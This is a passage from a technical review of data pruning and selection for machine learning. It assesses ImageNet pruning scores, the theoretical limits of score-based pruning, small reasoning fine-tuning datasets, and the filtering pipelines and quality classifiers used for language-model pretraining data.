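| Forgetting | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| Errors by ten different networks | 89.1 | 88.5 |

Sorscher and colleagues concluded that most existing scores scale poorly to ImageNet, and that the best allow a developer to drop about 20% of it. Dropping 20% at random lowers accuracy by only about one point, and the best score recovers most of that loss. With 60% of the data kept, every method gives accuracy about 1.5 points or more below that of the full dataset.

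Many of the differences between scores are also too small to trust. Training the same network repeatedly gave results that varied by about 0.54 points either way, and most entries come from a single run. EL2N with 20 networks even improved, from 89.7% to 90.4%, when the kept fraction fell from 80% to 70%. The ensemble score did best at 60%, but it was available only as a list marking 80% of images as important, so its 60% subset must be an arbitrary part of that list. The table does support the claim that cluster distance, which takes little compute and uses no labels, did about as well as memorization when 20% of images were dropped. Sorscher and colleagues add that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune, because its makers had already filtered out uninformative images.

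All the scores removed far more images from some categories than from others. To limit this, Sorscher and colleagues guaranteed every category at least half the images it would have had under equal pruning. An average category has about 1,280 images, so with 80% kept it would have at least 512. They describe this balancing as essential, and results were worse overall without it. However, it requires category labels, which weakens the claim that cluster distance is label-free. At 20% pruning, cluster distance seems to work without balancing, since unbalanced runs gave 90.1% to 90.6%, compared with 90.5% with balancing.

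Training for longer on the pruned set raised accuracy slightly, but the gain is within the variation between runs. With 20% of the examples dropped and the usual number of epochs, training takes 80% of the steps needed for the full dataset, and accuracy in this test was 90.2%. Increasing the steps to 88% or 92% of the full number raised accuracy to 90.5% or 90.6%, and training beyond that did not improve accuracy further. The extra steps reduce the saving in training from 20% to about 10%.

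### Pruning and transfer

Developers often pretrain a network on one large dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a smaller dataset for the task they care about. Sorscher and colleagues pruned the data for each stage in turn. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, networks pretrained on half of ImageNet matched or exceeded those pretrained on all of it. A network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did at least as well when fine-tuned on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on the whole dataset.

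Both results show that much of the data was redundant for CIFAR-10, but that is an easy task. Its ten categories are common animals and vehicles, which half of ImageNet still covers well, and finer distinctions might depend more on the missing images. The pretraining also used ImageNet's labels. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in self-supervised training, halving ImageNet at random lowered average accuracy by about 4.6 points at larger budgets.

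Pruning saved no computation in the fine-tuning experiment either. Sorscher and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 examples with ten networks that each made two passes over the dataset, or 20 passes in total. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset took only ten passes.

### Whether newer scores repay their cost

A developer who wants one model gains nothing from a score that requires a full training run on the whole dataset, since that run already produces the model. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose DUAL, a score that can be computed before training finishes. Over a window of several epochs, it multiplies one minus the average probability of the correct label by the standard deviation of that probability. An image with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.1. A mislabelled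 image with an average near 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores about 0.01, although EL2N would rank it among the hardest. Cho and colleagues then draw the subset partly at random, favouring easier images as they prune more.

On ImageNet, DUAL beat random selection and nine older scores at every level of pruning. But its scores took 60 epochs to compute, when training on the full dataset took only 90 and gave an accuracy of 73.1%. Adding the scoring run changes the comparison. In this table, cost is in epochs over the full dataset, so a final run of 90 epochs on half the images counts as 45:

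| Share dropped | Random: accuracy | Random: cost | DUAL: accuracy | DUAL: cost with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72.2% | 63 | 73.3% | 123 |
| 50% | 70.3% | 45 | 72.3% | 105 |
| 70% | 66.7% | 27 | 69.4% | 87 |
| 90% | 52.3% | 9 | 60.0% | 69 |

For a single model, random selection is the better choice. Dropping 30% of the images at random takes 63 epochs and gives 72.2% accuracy, while using DUAL to drop 90% takes 69 epochs and gives 60.0%. When DUAL drops half the images or fewer, scoring and training together take more compute than training on everything. DUAL can still save compute if the developer trains several models on the same subset. Dropping 30% with DUAL loses no accuracy and saves 27 epochs of training per model, so by the third model the total saving exceeds the compute used for scoring.

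DUAL does better on CIFAR-10, where scoring takes 30 epochs and full training takes 200. Scoring the images and training on half of them takes the equivalent of 130 epochs and gives 95.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 95.3% from the full dataset. With the same compute, a developer could train on a random 65% of the images, which by interpolation would give about 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, DUAL's advantage in the same comparison is only about 0.4 points, and both methods are more than four points below full training.

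Reusing scores works only if they suit later models. On CIFAR-100, Cho and colleagues used a small network's scores to choose 30% of the images for a larger network, which reached 66.4% accuracy, against 60.1% with random images. Scores are harder to reuse across training lengths. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) shows that scores from a run matched to the final training budget give better subsets than scores from an early stage of a longer run. A good subset can still work for many budgets. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), the better ImageNet subsets stayed better as the number of images seen in training rose from 250,000 to 32 million.

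The ranking of scores also depends on the setting. In an overview of published ImageNet results, *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) ranks every selection method above random choice, and highlights a score called Dyn-Unc for pruning a quarter of the dataset. Cho and colleagues found Dyn-Unc worse than random choice at every pruning level they tested, and attribute this to their shorter training runs. In *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026), which covers small classifiers for face photographs and film reviews, only the paper's new method matched or beat random choice at every subset size.

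Scores that require no training on the pool have the best chance of saving computation. For outlining objects in images, *Training-Free Dataset Pruning for Instance Segmentation* (2025) reports scoring times of seven seconds to three minutes on three datasets, compared with 13 minutes to 12 hours for EL2N. Its subsets also beat random ones when 60% to 90% of the images were removed. *Selectivity Drives Efficiency* (2026) reports total time, including selection, for networks that recognise places from photographs. Dropping 30% of one dataset cut that total from 3.5 hours to 2.8.

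Such totals depend on what researchers leave out. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.1 minutes for scoring a million ImageNet images with a simple uncertainty score, which can't include training the network that does the scoring. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) excludes the training of a downloaded embedding model from its total. That is reasonable for someone who downloads the model, but the model brings in knowledge from other data, so the comparison with random choice no longer measures the benefit of selection alone.

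Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, avoided this problem by starting from scratch. They trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 11.5 million pairs from the web. They used that model to pick the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption matched best, then trained a new model on those. Average performance on 38 tasks rose from 13.5 to 15.6 over four such rounds, but a single model trained on all the pairs for as long as the four rounds combined reached 18.4.

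Nicolicioiu and colleagues got slightly better results with a gentler method. They kept training one model, periodically used it to rescore the data, and showed it the best-matching pairs twice as often without discarding the rest. With the same number of training examples, its accuracy on ImageNet was 9.4% to 9.6%, compared with 9.0% for unfiltered data, but the average over all tasks improved by less than the variation between runs. They didn't count the time spent scoring. If scoring a pair takes a third of the computation of training on it, rescoring increased the computation by about 30%, and they acknowledge that this could have been used for more training on the full dataset.

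## When pruning makes a model worse

A pruned dataset is no longer a fair sample of the pool, so a model trained on it can learn a different rule from the one that produced the data, or in the worst case the opposite rule. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) demonstrates the worst case on an artificial dataset. In its simplest version, each input is a number x between −2.5 and 2.5, and its label is "plus" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2, 88% of labels are plus and 12% are minus. The developer scores each example by the gap between its label (1 for plus, 0 for minus) and this probability, which gives the same ranking as EL2N, and keeps the examples with the largest gaps. At x = 2, the gap is 0.12 for a plus and 0.88 for a minus.

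About a quarter of all the examples carry the less likely label for their position, and these are the examples with gaps above 0.5. A developer who keeps the top 20% therefore keeps only examples of this kind. Every remaining plus lies to the left of zero and every remaining minus to the right, so a model trained on them gets about 75% of new labels wrong, compared with 25% for the best possible model. A more accurate score would not help, because this one already uses the true probabilities. A larger pool would not help either, because its top 20% would have the same make-up.

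### What the theorems rule out

Ayed and Hayou analyse all pruning methods that score each example separately and keep the best-scoring fraction. In a large pool, such a method works like a fixed score cutoff, so some kinds of example never reach the model, however much data the developer collects. Random pruning instead removes about the same proportion of every kind.

A pruning method is called consistent if, as the pool grows, the average loss on the kept examples approaches the average loss on new data, whatever the model's weights. A weaker property, validity, requires only that training on the kept examples eventually leads to the best weights available to the model. Random pruning has both properties. If a method is not valid, its error levels off above the best achievable level, and random pruning overtakes it once there is enough data. Even when a method is valid, consistency matters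 to a developer who compares model designs on a pruned dataset, because without it the losses measured there may rank the designs wrongly.

For problems with two categories, Ayed and Hayou prove that no score-based method is consistent for every model if the models include ones flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. If the score also depends on the labels, and some inputs can have either label, the method is invalid for large enough models once the kept fraction falls below some threshold. For scores that ignore labels, they prove without assuming such flexibility that, for practically any model and any score, there is a dataset on which the method is invalid at small kept fractions. They construct this dataset by putting most of the data where the score ranks examples as unimportant, so that the kept examples come from a small and unrepresentative remainder.

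None of these theorems specifies the threshold. The figure of 30%, below which Ayed and Hayou consider score-based pruning generally unsuitable, comes from experiments. The theorem about datasets shows only that every score fails on some dataset, so a given score may still work on the dataset a developer has. Ayed and Hayou's conclusion that such methods "cannot be used to beat the power law scaling" is therefore stronger than what they prove.

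Ayed and Hayou's result also conflicts less with the positive result of Sorscher and colleagues than it seems to. In the perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the teacher's boundary fits any subset of the examples perfectly, and the number of weights grows with the dataset. Ayed and Hayou hold the model fixed as the pool grows, and they acknowledge that their proofs don't cover a model that grows too. Their own tests are consistent with this. They trained small networks on three artificial datasets of a million examples each, scoring examples with GraNd, a close relative of EL2N. Given enough data, pruning beat the power law on the dataset where a flat boundary separated the classes without noise. On the other two, which had more complicated boundaries and in one case noise, pruning did badly when only a small fraction of the examples was kept.

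### Random pruning as a rival

Ayed and Hayou then tested three scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, computing them after one or five epochs of training. Besides GraNd, they used the uncertainty of the network's prediction and DeepFool, which measures how much an image has to change before the network classifies it differently. When less than about 30% of the data was kept, the scores generally gave lower accuracy than random pruning, although DeepFool came close to random pruning when computed after one epoch.

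Scores from so early in training are rough, and better scores can work well when less than 30% of the data is kept. When Cho and colleagues kept the 30% of ImageNet images with the highest DUAL scores, accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with random images. When they kept only 10%, the advantage fell to 0.8 points. Drawing the 10% partly at random increased the advantage to 7.7 points, so most of the gain at that size came from replacing the hard cutoff.

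Ayed and Hayou propose a similar fix. They choose most of the subset by score and the rest at random from the examples the score rejected. In training, they give the random examples extra weight to make up for the ones left out. Suppose a developer keeps 200,000 examples from a pool of a million, 180,000 by score and 20,000 at random. The random examples represent the 820,000 that the score rejected, so each counts 41 times. This makes any score-based method consistent, as long as some of the subset is random.

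The repair removes the lasting error but does not always beat random pruning. In a version of the opening example with 20 inputs, the repaired method needed a third to a half as many examples as random pruning for the same error, but random pruning was better when 10% of the data was kept. The weights are probably the reason. If a tenth of that 10% is chosen at random, each random example counts 91 times, so relatively few examples represent nine tenths of the pool. On CIFAR, the repaired scores could beat random pruning when Ayed and Hayou chose the best share of random examples for each setting. Some of these gains were too small to be significant, and Ayed and Hayou say that the right share may be hard to find in practice.

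Pruning can also remove far more of some categories than of others, as Sorscher and colleagues saw on ImageNet. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing pruning methods can bias the trained classifier in ways that average accuracy may not reveal.

### When the labels are wrong

The perceptron theory assumes that every label is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* drops this assumption and uses three directions, each perpendicular to its own flat boundary. The first determines the true labels, the second is the labeller's and determines the training labels, and the third is used by the pruner to judge which examples are hard. As with the teacher and student, the angle between any two directions gives the share of inputs they label differently, so the angle between the first two gives the share of training labels that are wrong.

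The student learns by least squares, choosing weights that bring its outputs as close as possible to 1 for a plus and −1 for a minus. The paper derives a formula for the student's error from the three angles, the pruning rule and the number of examples per weight. The formula is exact when there are very many inputs and examples. In 15 simulated settings with 200 inputs, it was off by 1.8% on average and always by less than 5%.

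The main theorem assumes a very large pool and an almost perfect pruner, and compares all the ways of keeping a given share of the examples. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labeller is also almost perfect, but keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the labeller makes mistakes.

This is because the labeller's mistakes are concentrated near the true boundary. If the labeller's direction is 18 degrees from the truth, 10% of all labels are wrong. About 42% are wrong in the tenth of the pool nearest the true boundary, compared with fewer than one in a million in the farthest tenth. With unlimited data, a student trained on the whole pool learns the labeller's boundary and has a 10% error rate. By the same formulas, training on the hardest tenth gives an error rate of about 9.9%, while training on the easiest tenth recovers the true boundary almost exactly.

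A developer with such a good pruner could use it to correct the labels. The theory rules this out by assuming that the learner sees only which examples the pruner keeps. That assumption may be reasonable when the pruner is a person who approves or rejects examples, but not when it is a model the developer controls.

The paper then compares the hardest examples with a random selection of the same size, for a small pool of 100 examples and a large one of 5,000. This table shows how much of the pool gave the lowest error:

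| | Accurate labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Little data (100 examples) | All of it | All of it |
| Much data (5,000 examples) | A small, hard subset | All of it |

The settings for this comparison are partly unclear. The accurate labeller is identical to the truth, yet in that case the paper lists a pruner that matches the truth perfectly and is also at a 60-degree angle to the labeller, which is impossible.

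In the one favourable case, the subset beats the whole pool partly because the student is trained by least squares, which counts an output of 3 for an easy example labelled +1 as an error of 2. Reducing that error shifts the weights and disturbs the boundary between the classes, and dropping the easy examples avoids this. With correct labels, a perfect pruner and a very large pool, a standard calculation shows that training on the hardest tenth gives about a sixth of the error of training on the whole pool. A student trained for the widest gap between the classes, as in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, so it would gain much less from dropping the easy ones.

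### The same theory on ImageNet

In the ImageNet tests, the researchers used one model to label the images and rank them by difficulty, then trained a new network on the easiest or the hardest. The easy examples gave better results when the first model had been trained on only 160,000 images, but the hard ones gave better results when it had been trained on all 1.2 million. In the second case, the new network performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels. The paper shows these results only as curves, with error rates of roughly 45% to 60% for the smaller dataset and 30% to 55% for the larger.

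The switch from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence for the theory's claim about poor labellers. The amount of data and the quality of the labels rose together, so either could have caused the switch. In the noiseless perceptron theory, keeping easy examples already helps when the dataset is small. The theorem also requires a pruner much better than the labeller, which is impossible when they are the same model.

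In another test, the model labelled the data and retrained on its own labels over several rounds. Its performance got steadily worse when it trained on everything, a problem known as model collapse, but held steady when it trained only on hard examples. The paper describes these examples as valid as well as hard, which suggests that the researchers had also removed wrong labels. If so, the result doesn't contradict the advice to keep easy examples when labels are poor.

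### When a subset beats the full sample

On real data, too, training on a subset can work better than training on everything. Kolossov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether street photographs from KITTI-360, a driving dataset, contained a car. A surrogate model estimated the probability p that each photograph contained one, and they kept each photograph with a probability proportional to [p(1 − p)]^α, capped at one. A photograph with p = 0.5 is about five times as likely to be kept as one with p = 0.99 if α = 0.5, and about 640 times as likely if α = 2.

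Training on subsets that mildly favoured uncertain photographs gave a lower test error than training on all 34,345, as long as the subset kept at least about 40% of them. The surrogate model had learned from only 1,472 other photographs, so about 15,200 labels in total did at least as well as 34,345. The improvement therefore can't come just from extra data reaching the final model through the surrogate. When less than 30% of the photographs were kept, mildly favouring uncertain ones worked much better than keeping only the most uncertain.

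Kolossov and colleagues attribute the advantage to a mismatch between the model and the data. No subset can beat the full sample if the labels follow exactly the form the model assumes and there are many examples per parameter. But they prove that when the labels don't follow that form, dropping some examples can lower the error in both linear and logistic regression. Using least squares to fit labels of 1 and −1 creates this kind of mismatch, which is consistent with the favourable case in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*.

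These gains come from training on the subset without weighting the examples, whereas Ayed and Hayou use weights to undo the effect of selection. Kolossov and colleagues show that such weighting can greatly increase error. In one example with a single input, the best weighted scheme has more than 30 times the squared error of the best unweighted one when only a small fraction of the data is kept. Unweighted selection is safe only if the kept examples lead to the same best model parameters as the full pool, which is essentially what Ayed and Hayou call validity. Kolossov and colleagues select examples without using the labels, so the mix of labels for any given input doesn't change. If the model has the right form, the best parameters don't change either. The score in the opening example uses the labels, so it can reverse the best parameters.

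### Why a better surrogate may select worse data

Strong and weak surrogate models selected data about equally well from the full set of street photographs, but when Kolossov and colleagues reduced the pool to 3,434 photographs, the weakest surrogate selected the best data.

They use a simpler problem to explain how this can happen. A developer must estimate the share of positive labels in several groups. If the shares were known, the best number of labels to collect from each group would be proportional to √[s(1 − s)], where s is the share. Suppose a surrogate puts the share at 1% in one group and 40% in another. If the developer relied on these estimates, they would collect about five times as many labels from the second group as from the first. But if each estimate could be 10 points too low, the developer should plan for shares of 11% and 50%, and collect only 1.6 times as many.

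So the safest choice is to select data as though the labels were less predictable than the surrogate's estimates imply. A weak surrogate may do this by accident if its predictions are less confident. A strong one can still be useful, but its probabilities need softening before they are used to select data. Kolossov and colleagues show that such a result is possible, but not that this is what happened with the photographs.

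### A thousand examples for mathematical reasoning

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, became the best-known cases of small, carefully chosen datasets. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an already pretrained language model, on roughly 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* collects their results on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The original model solved 16.5% of the questions. Fine-tuning on s1's full pool of 59,000 examples raised this to 53.3%, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 selected from that pool raised it to 56.7%. A model fine-tuned on 114,000 examples from another project scored 50.2%.

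The hardest questions followed a different pattern. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, divided the AIME questions into four levels and measured accuracy over eight attempts at each question. On the second-hardest level, which they call Hard, more data generally helped:

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on Hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
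| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

The models trained on the two largest datasets come from other projects, so the dip at 114,000 may reflect a difference in the data rather than its amount. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, levelling off at about 65%. Models that also used reinforcement learning or external tools such as Python exceeded that level.

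Sun and colleagues attribute the slow progress to errors that compound over many steps. On one geometry problem, the s1 model succeeded at four successive steps in 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a 33% chance of solving the whole problem, close to the 37.5% they observed.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* explains both patterns through the quality of the labeller, which it identifies with the original language model. It argues that this model labels most AIME questions well, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but labels the hardest questions poorly and needs much more data there. But a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, as the paper notes elsewhere, so the quality of the labels does not depend on what the original model could solve.

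The s1 comparison is also weaker evidence for selection than it looks. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single question. Sun and colleagues found that a carefully chosen dataset and a random one differed by only about one percentage point at this small scale. Training on 500 or more randomly chosen solutions in R1's style raised accuracy on the medium questions from about 10% to about 90%, whichever branch of mathematics the solutions came from. Shorter solutions, or solutions written by a Gemini model, led to lower accuracy.

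The original model had already learned the mathematics for those questions from a very large body of text. It apparently lacked only the habit of writing long solutions in which it checks and corrects its work, and it could learn that from almost any sample of such solutions. Its success with 1,000 fine-tuning examples is therefore weak evidence about how much of the earlier text a developer could have discarded.

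## How text is pruned for language-model pretraining

Language-model developers discard a far larger share of their data than anyone has removed from ImageNet without losing accuracy. Unlike ImageNet, a raw web crawl contains everything the crawler found, mostly in languages the developer may not want.

### From web page to training document

An English page on mending a bicycle puncture might be stored in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program first extracts the text from the page's HTML. Then fastText, a small, fast text classifier, estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the developer drops pages that score below a threshold.

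Hand-written rules come next. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical ones. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, the average word length must be 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30% of the lines may be duplicates. The puncture guide passes, but a shop page that repeats "add to basket" beside every product may fail. A badly chosen rule can waste a lot of text. For example, a rule from the older C4 dataset, which checks whether lines end in punctuation, removes about 30% of tokens. The newer FineWeb dataset uses milder rules instead.

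The developer then removes near-copies, usually with MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. If fifty sites have copied the puncture guide, one copy stays. Finally, a learned classifier gives each remaining page a quality score, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text survives. They started from a random sample of about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text and applied the filters behind two well-known public datasets, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline:

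| Filter | Share of raw tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb: all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, then duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Each of the first three figures is for one filter applied alone. If these filters were independent, only 6.4% of the text would pass all three, but 13% passes these and several other filters because they remove some of the same text. For example, a page in Japanese fails both the English filter and the common-word filter.

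Much of the apparent severity of pruning also comes from removing text that isn't in English. Of the English text, RefinedWeb keeps almost half and DCLM-Baseline about 7%. The published DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6%. A slightly larger share survived in the test, possibly because a small sample contains fewer duplicate pages.

### Duplicates in meaning

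MinHash misses documents that say the same thing in different words, and it can miss pages built from one template. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found dense groups of automatically generated Nike shoe adverts in web text that had already been deduplicated with MinHash.

An earlier method, SemDeDup, deals with these by comparing embeddings instead of words. It groups the documents into clusters and, within each cluster, removes those whose embeddings are almost the same as another's. D4 first uses SemDeDup to remove a quarter of the documents, then clusters the rest again and discards those closest to the cluster centres, using the label-free score that Sorscher and colleagues developed for ImageNet. Removing near-copies first keeps large groups of them from forming their own clusters. Leaving out the second clustering made the results significantly worse.

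To test D4 at their largest scale, Tirumala and colleagues trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One trained on a random sample of the web text, and the other on text that D4 selected from a pool four times as large as that sample. The D4 model reached the other model's final perplexity in about 20% fewer training steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks at the end of training was about two points higher.

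Most of the saving remains after subtracting the compute used to select the data. The shorter training run saved about 4,300 GPU hours, and computing embeddings for 400 billion tokens took 888. If 4,300 hours is 20% of the full run, the net saving is about 16%. Many of the image scores took most of a training run to compute. The embeddings took a much smaller share because the model that produced them had only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the final one.

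However, D4 always raised the loss on held-out web pages. Typical web pages lie in the dense regions that D4 thins out, so the model trained on fewer pages like them. Loss fell on a collection of instructions and answers, and this loss tracked benchmark accuracy better than loss on web pages did. Among the smaller models in the study, lower loss on web text tended to go with slightly lower benchmark accuracy. A developer who judged D4 by loss on a random sample of the pool would have rejected it.

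### Perplexity under a reference model

Another approach scores each document by its perplexity under an already trained reference model. Perplexity measures how hard the document is for the model to predict, and equals e raised to the power of the model's average loss on the document. A loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 5 gives about 150. Marion and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of pruning for pretraining data, as did Ankner and colleagues (2024), who used small reference models.

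It isn't obvious which end of the ranking to discard. Legal notices and other boilerplate have low perplexity because the reference model was trained on many similar texts, and a new model would learn little from another copy. Garbled text has very high perplexity, but so does good writing on a subject that was rare in the reference model's training data. Mislabelled photographs cause the same difficulty for EL2N.

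*ScalingFilter* (2024) scores a text by the difference in its loss between a smaller and a larger model. Both models predict boilerplate well and random characters poorly, so a large difference suggests the text has patterns that only the larger model has learned. Xu and colleagues describe a method that uses token frequencies instead of a reference model and cuts filtering time by a factor of more than 1,000.

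In the best-known comparison of selection methods, DCLM's developers found that a simple fastText classifier selected better data than perplexity filtering, embedding-based methods, or quality ratings from a language model, according to Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns from examples of text that someone considers good. For DCLM-Baseline, the good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and from answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were ordinary RefinedWeb pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated web pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce its ratings.

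Mizrahi and colleagues tested the DCLM classifier by training models of about 7 billion parameters on RefinedWeb text or on only the 10% of it that the classifier scored highest. With 140 billion training tokens, this filtering raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 61.0%. With 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the average from 63.3% to 64.8%. Repeated runs on a similar dataset varied by only about 0.24 points, so both gains are probably real. The rules had already been applied to RefinedWeb, so these gains reflect the benefit of the classifier alone.

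About half of the five-point gain comes from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The unfiltered model scored 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the filtered model scored 52.8%. The classifier's effect on training efficiency also varied by benchmark. The compute multiplier averaged 2.6, but it was 10.2 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.0 (no gain) on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

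This unevenness reflects how developers choose the good examples. DCLM's developers tried many candidates and kept those that led to better benchmark scores. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, took a similar approach, assuming that examples which improve a model when it trains on them will also train a good classifier. Its final set combined instruction data, textbook-style text written by language models, and selected web pages. "Quality" here largely means usefulness for the tests the developers had in mind, although later methods target specific tasks more directly.

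A classifier can also give pages high scores for superficial features. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) filtered web text more and more strictly with a simple classifier while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao attributes the fall to very strict filtering, which favours pages that merely look like the good examples. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a milder form of this weakness. Xu and colleagues report that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed its classification of about 7% of them.

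Many later scores depend on language models' behaviour instead of the text's style. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) favours documents on which different models' losses best predict those models' abilities. Other methods use the gradients of the model being trained. But Xu and colleagues find that rules and separate classifiers are still standard for building large open datasets, because applying them to trillions of tokens takes less computation.

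### What the classifier selects

Developers usually justify these classifiers by saying that good text is scarce, so they need to find web pages that resemble it. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether the selected pages do resemble good text. They trained classifiers on several collections of good text, used each classifier to filter a large web dataset at different levels of strictness, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. They never trained a model on the same text twice.

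Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, but the models' loss on the good text fell at first and then rose. The loss should have kept falling if the selected pages were becoming more like that text. With two of the collections, the most strictly filtered data gave a higher loss than unfiltered data. Stricter filtering improved both measures only when the classifier used ARC-Easy itself as the good text.

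The reason is that a classifier compares two collections. If it is as accurate as possible and sees equal numbers of good and ordinary documents, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good collection and on the web. Suppose that personal anecdotes make up 10% of the good text and 5% of the web, while explanations of scientific experiments make up 1% of the good text and 0.01% of the web. The anecdotes score 0.67 and the explanations 0.99. A strict filter keeps only the explanations, even though anecdotes are ten times as common in the good text, and a model trained on the result will predict anecdotes badly.

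Nait Saada and colleagues saw this pattern when they divided one good collection into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. For comparison, they tried a method that chooses web pages to match a good collection as a whole. This method gave a lower loss on that collection but lower benchmark accuracy than the classifier, except when the collection was ARC-Easy.

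They also argue that filtered web text can be better training data than the "good" text the classifier learned to recognise, but their experiment does not establish this. Their "good" dataset was the top 20% of web text according to one classifier, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that dataset, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text according to the second classifier scored 53.8%. Both datasets are filtered web text, so the result may show only that stricter filtering helped on this benchmark.

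Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. A model trained on the cleaner of two datasets may learn so much faster that it outperforms a model trained on the dirtier one, even on the dirtier text. This mostly happened when they created dirty data by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they compared subsets chosen by the classifier. They infer that the classifier's score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of general quality. Most of their accuracy figures come from ARC-Easy, so the gains could also come from finding more text that resembles school science.

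### Choosing between datasets with small runs

Loss on ordinary web text, or even on good text, can favour the worse filter, so developers usually compare filters by training small models and testing them on benchmarks. This assumes that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* with 25 datasets that differed in their sources, duplicate removal and filtering. They trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each size.

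In about 80% of the 300 possible pairings of the 25 datasets, the dataset that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion, compared with 50% expected by chance. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which makes compute grow with the square of model size, so the smaller runs took about 2% of the compute of the larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small runs and extrapolating to the larger size. For the same compute, none predicted the better dataset more accurately than comparing runs at a single small size.

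Many of the remaining 20% may be near-ties, because repeated runs at 1 billion parameters differed by up to two points on some datasets. The result also depends on the benchmark. ARC-Easy was predictable with about a hundred-thousandth of the large runs' compute, but the reading test BoolQ was hardly predictable until the models were full size.

Researchers can learn more from small models by measuring the probability they assign to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong but still assign a higher probability to the right solution after training on better data. Using this measure on models trained with only 0.01% of the target compute, researchers predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two for programming. The measure did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics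 benchmarks.

However, *DataDecide* uses a small target model of 1 billion parameters and covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters. Ranking datasets at one small size also doesn't show whether the order will later reverse, as Mohri and colleagues found at high compute, where unfiltered text overtook every filtered version.

### A constant saving or a better exponent

If filtering only saves a constant factor, the curves for filtered and unfiltered data should never cross. The 80% agreement in *DataDecide* is roughly consistent with this, over an increase in compute of about 44-fold. But Magnusson and colleagues saw many of the curves cross, and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

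The results for the DCLM classifier suggest that its advantage may even shrink. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of training tokens, the unfiltered model needs about 4.8 times as many tokens as the filtered one to reach 61.0%, but only about 2.5 times as many to reach 63.3%. These estimates rest on two measurements per dataset, and the true curves probably flatten as they rise, which would bring the two ratios closer together, but the figures give no evidence that the advantage grows.

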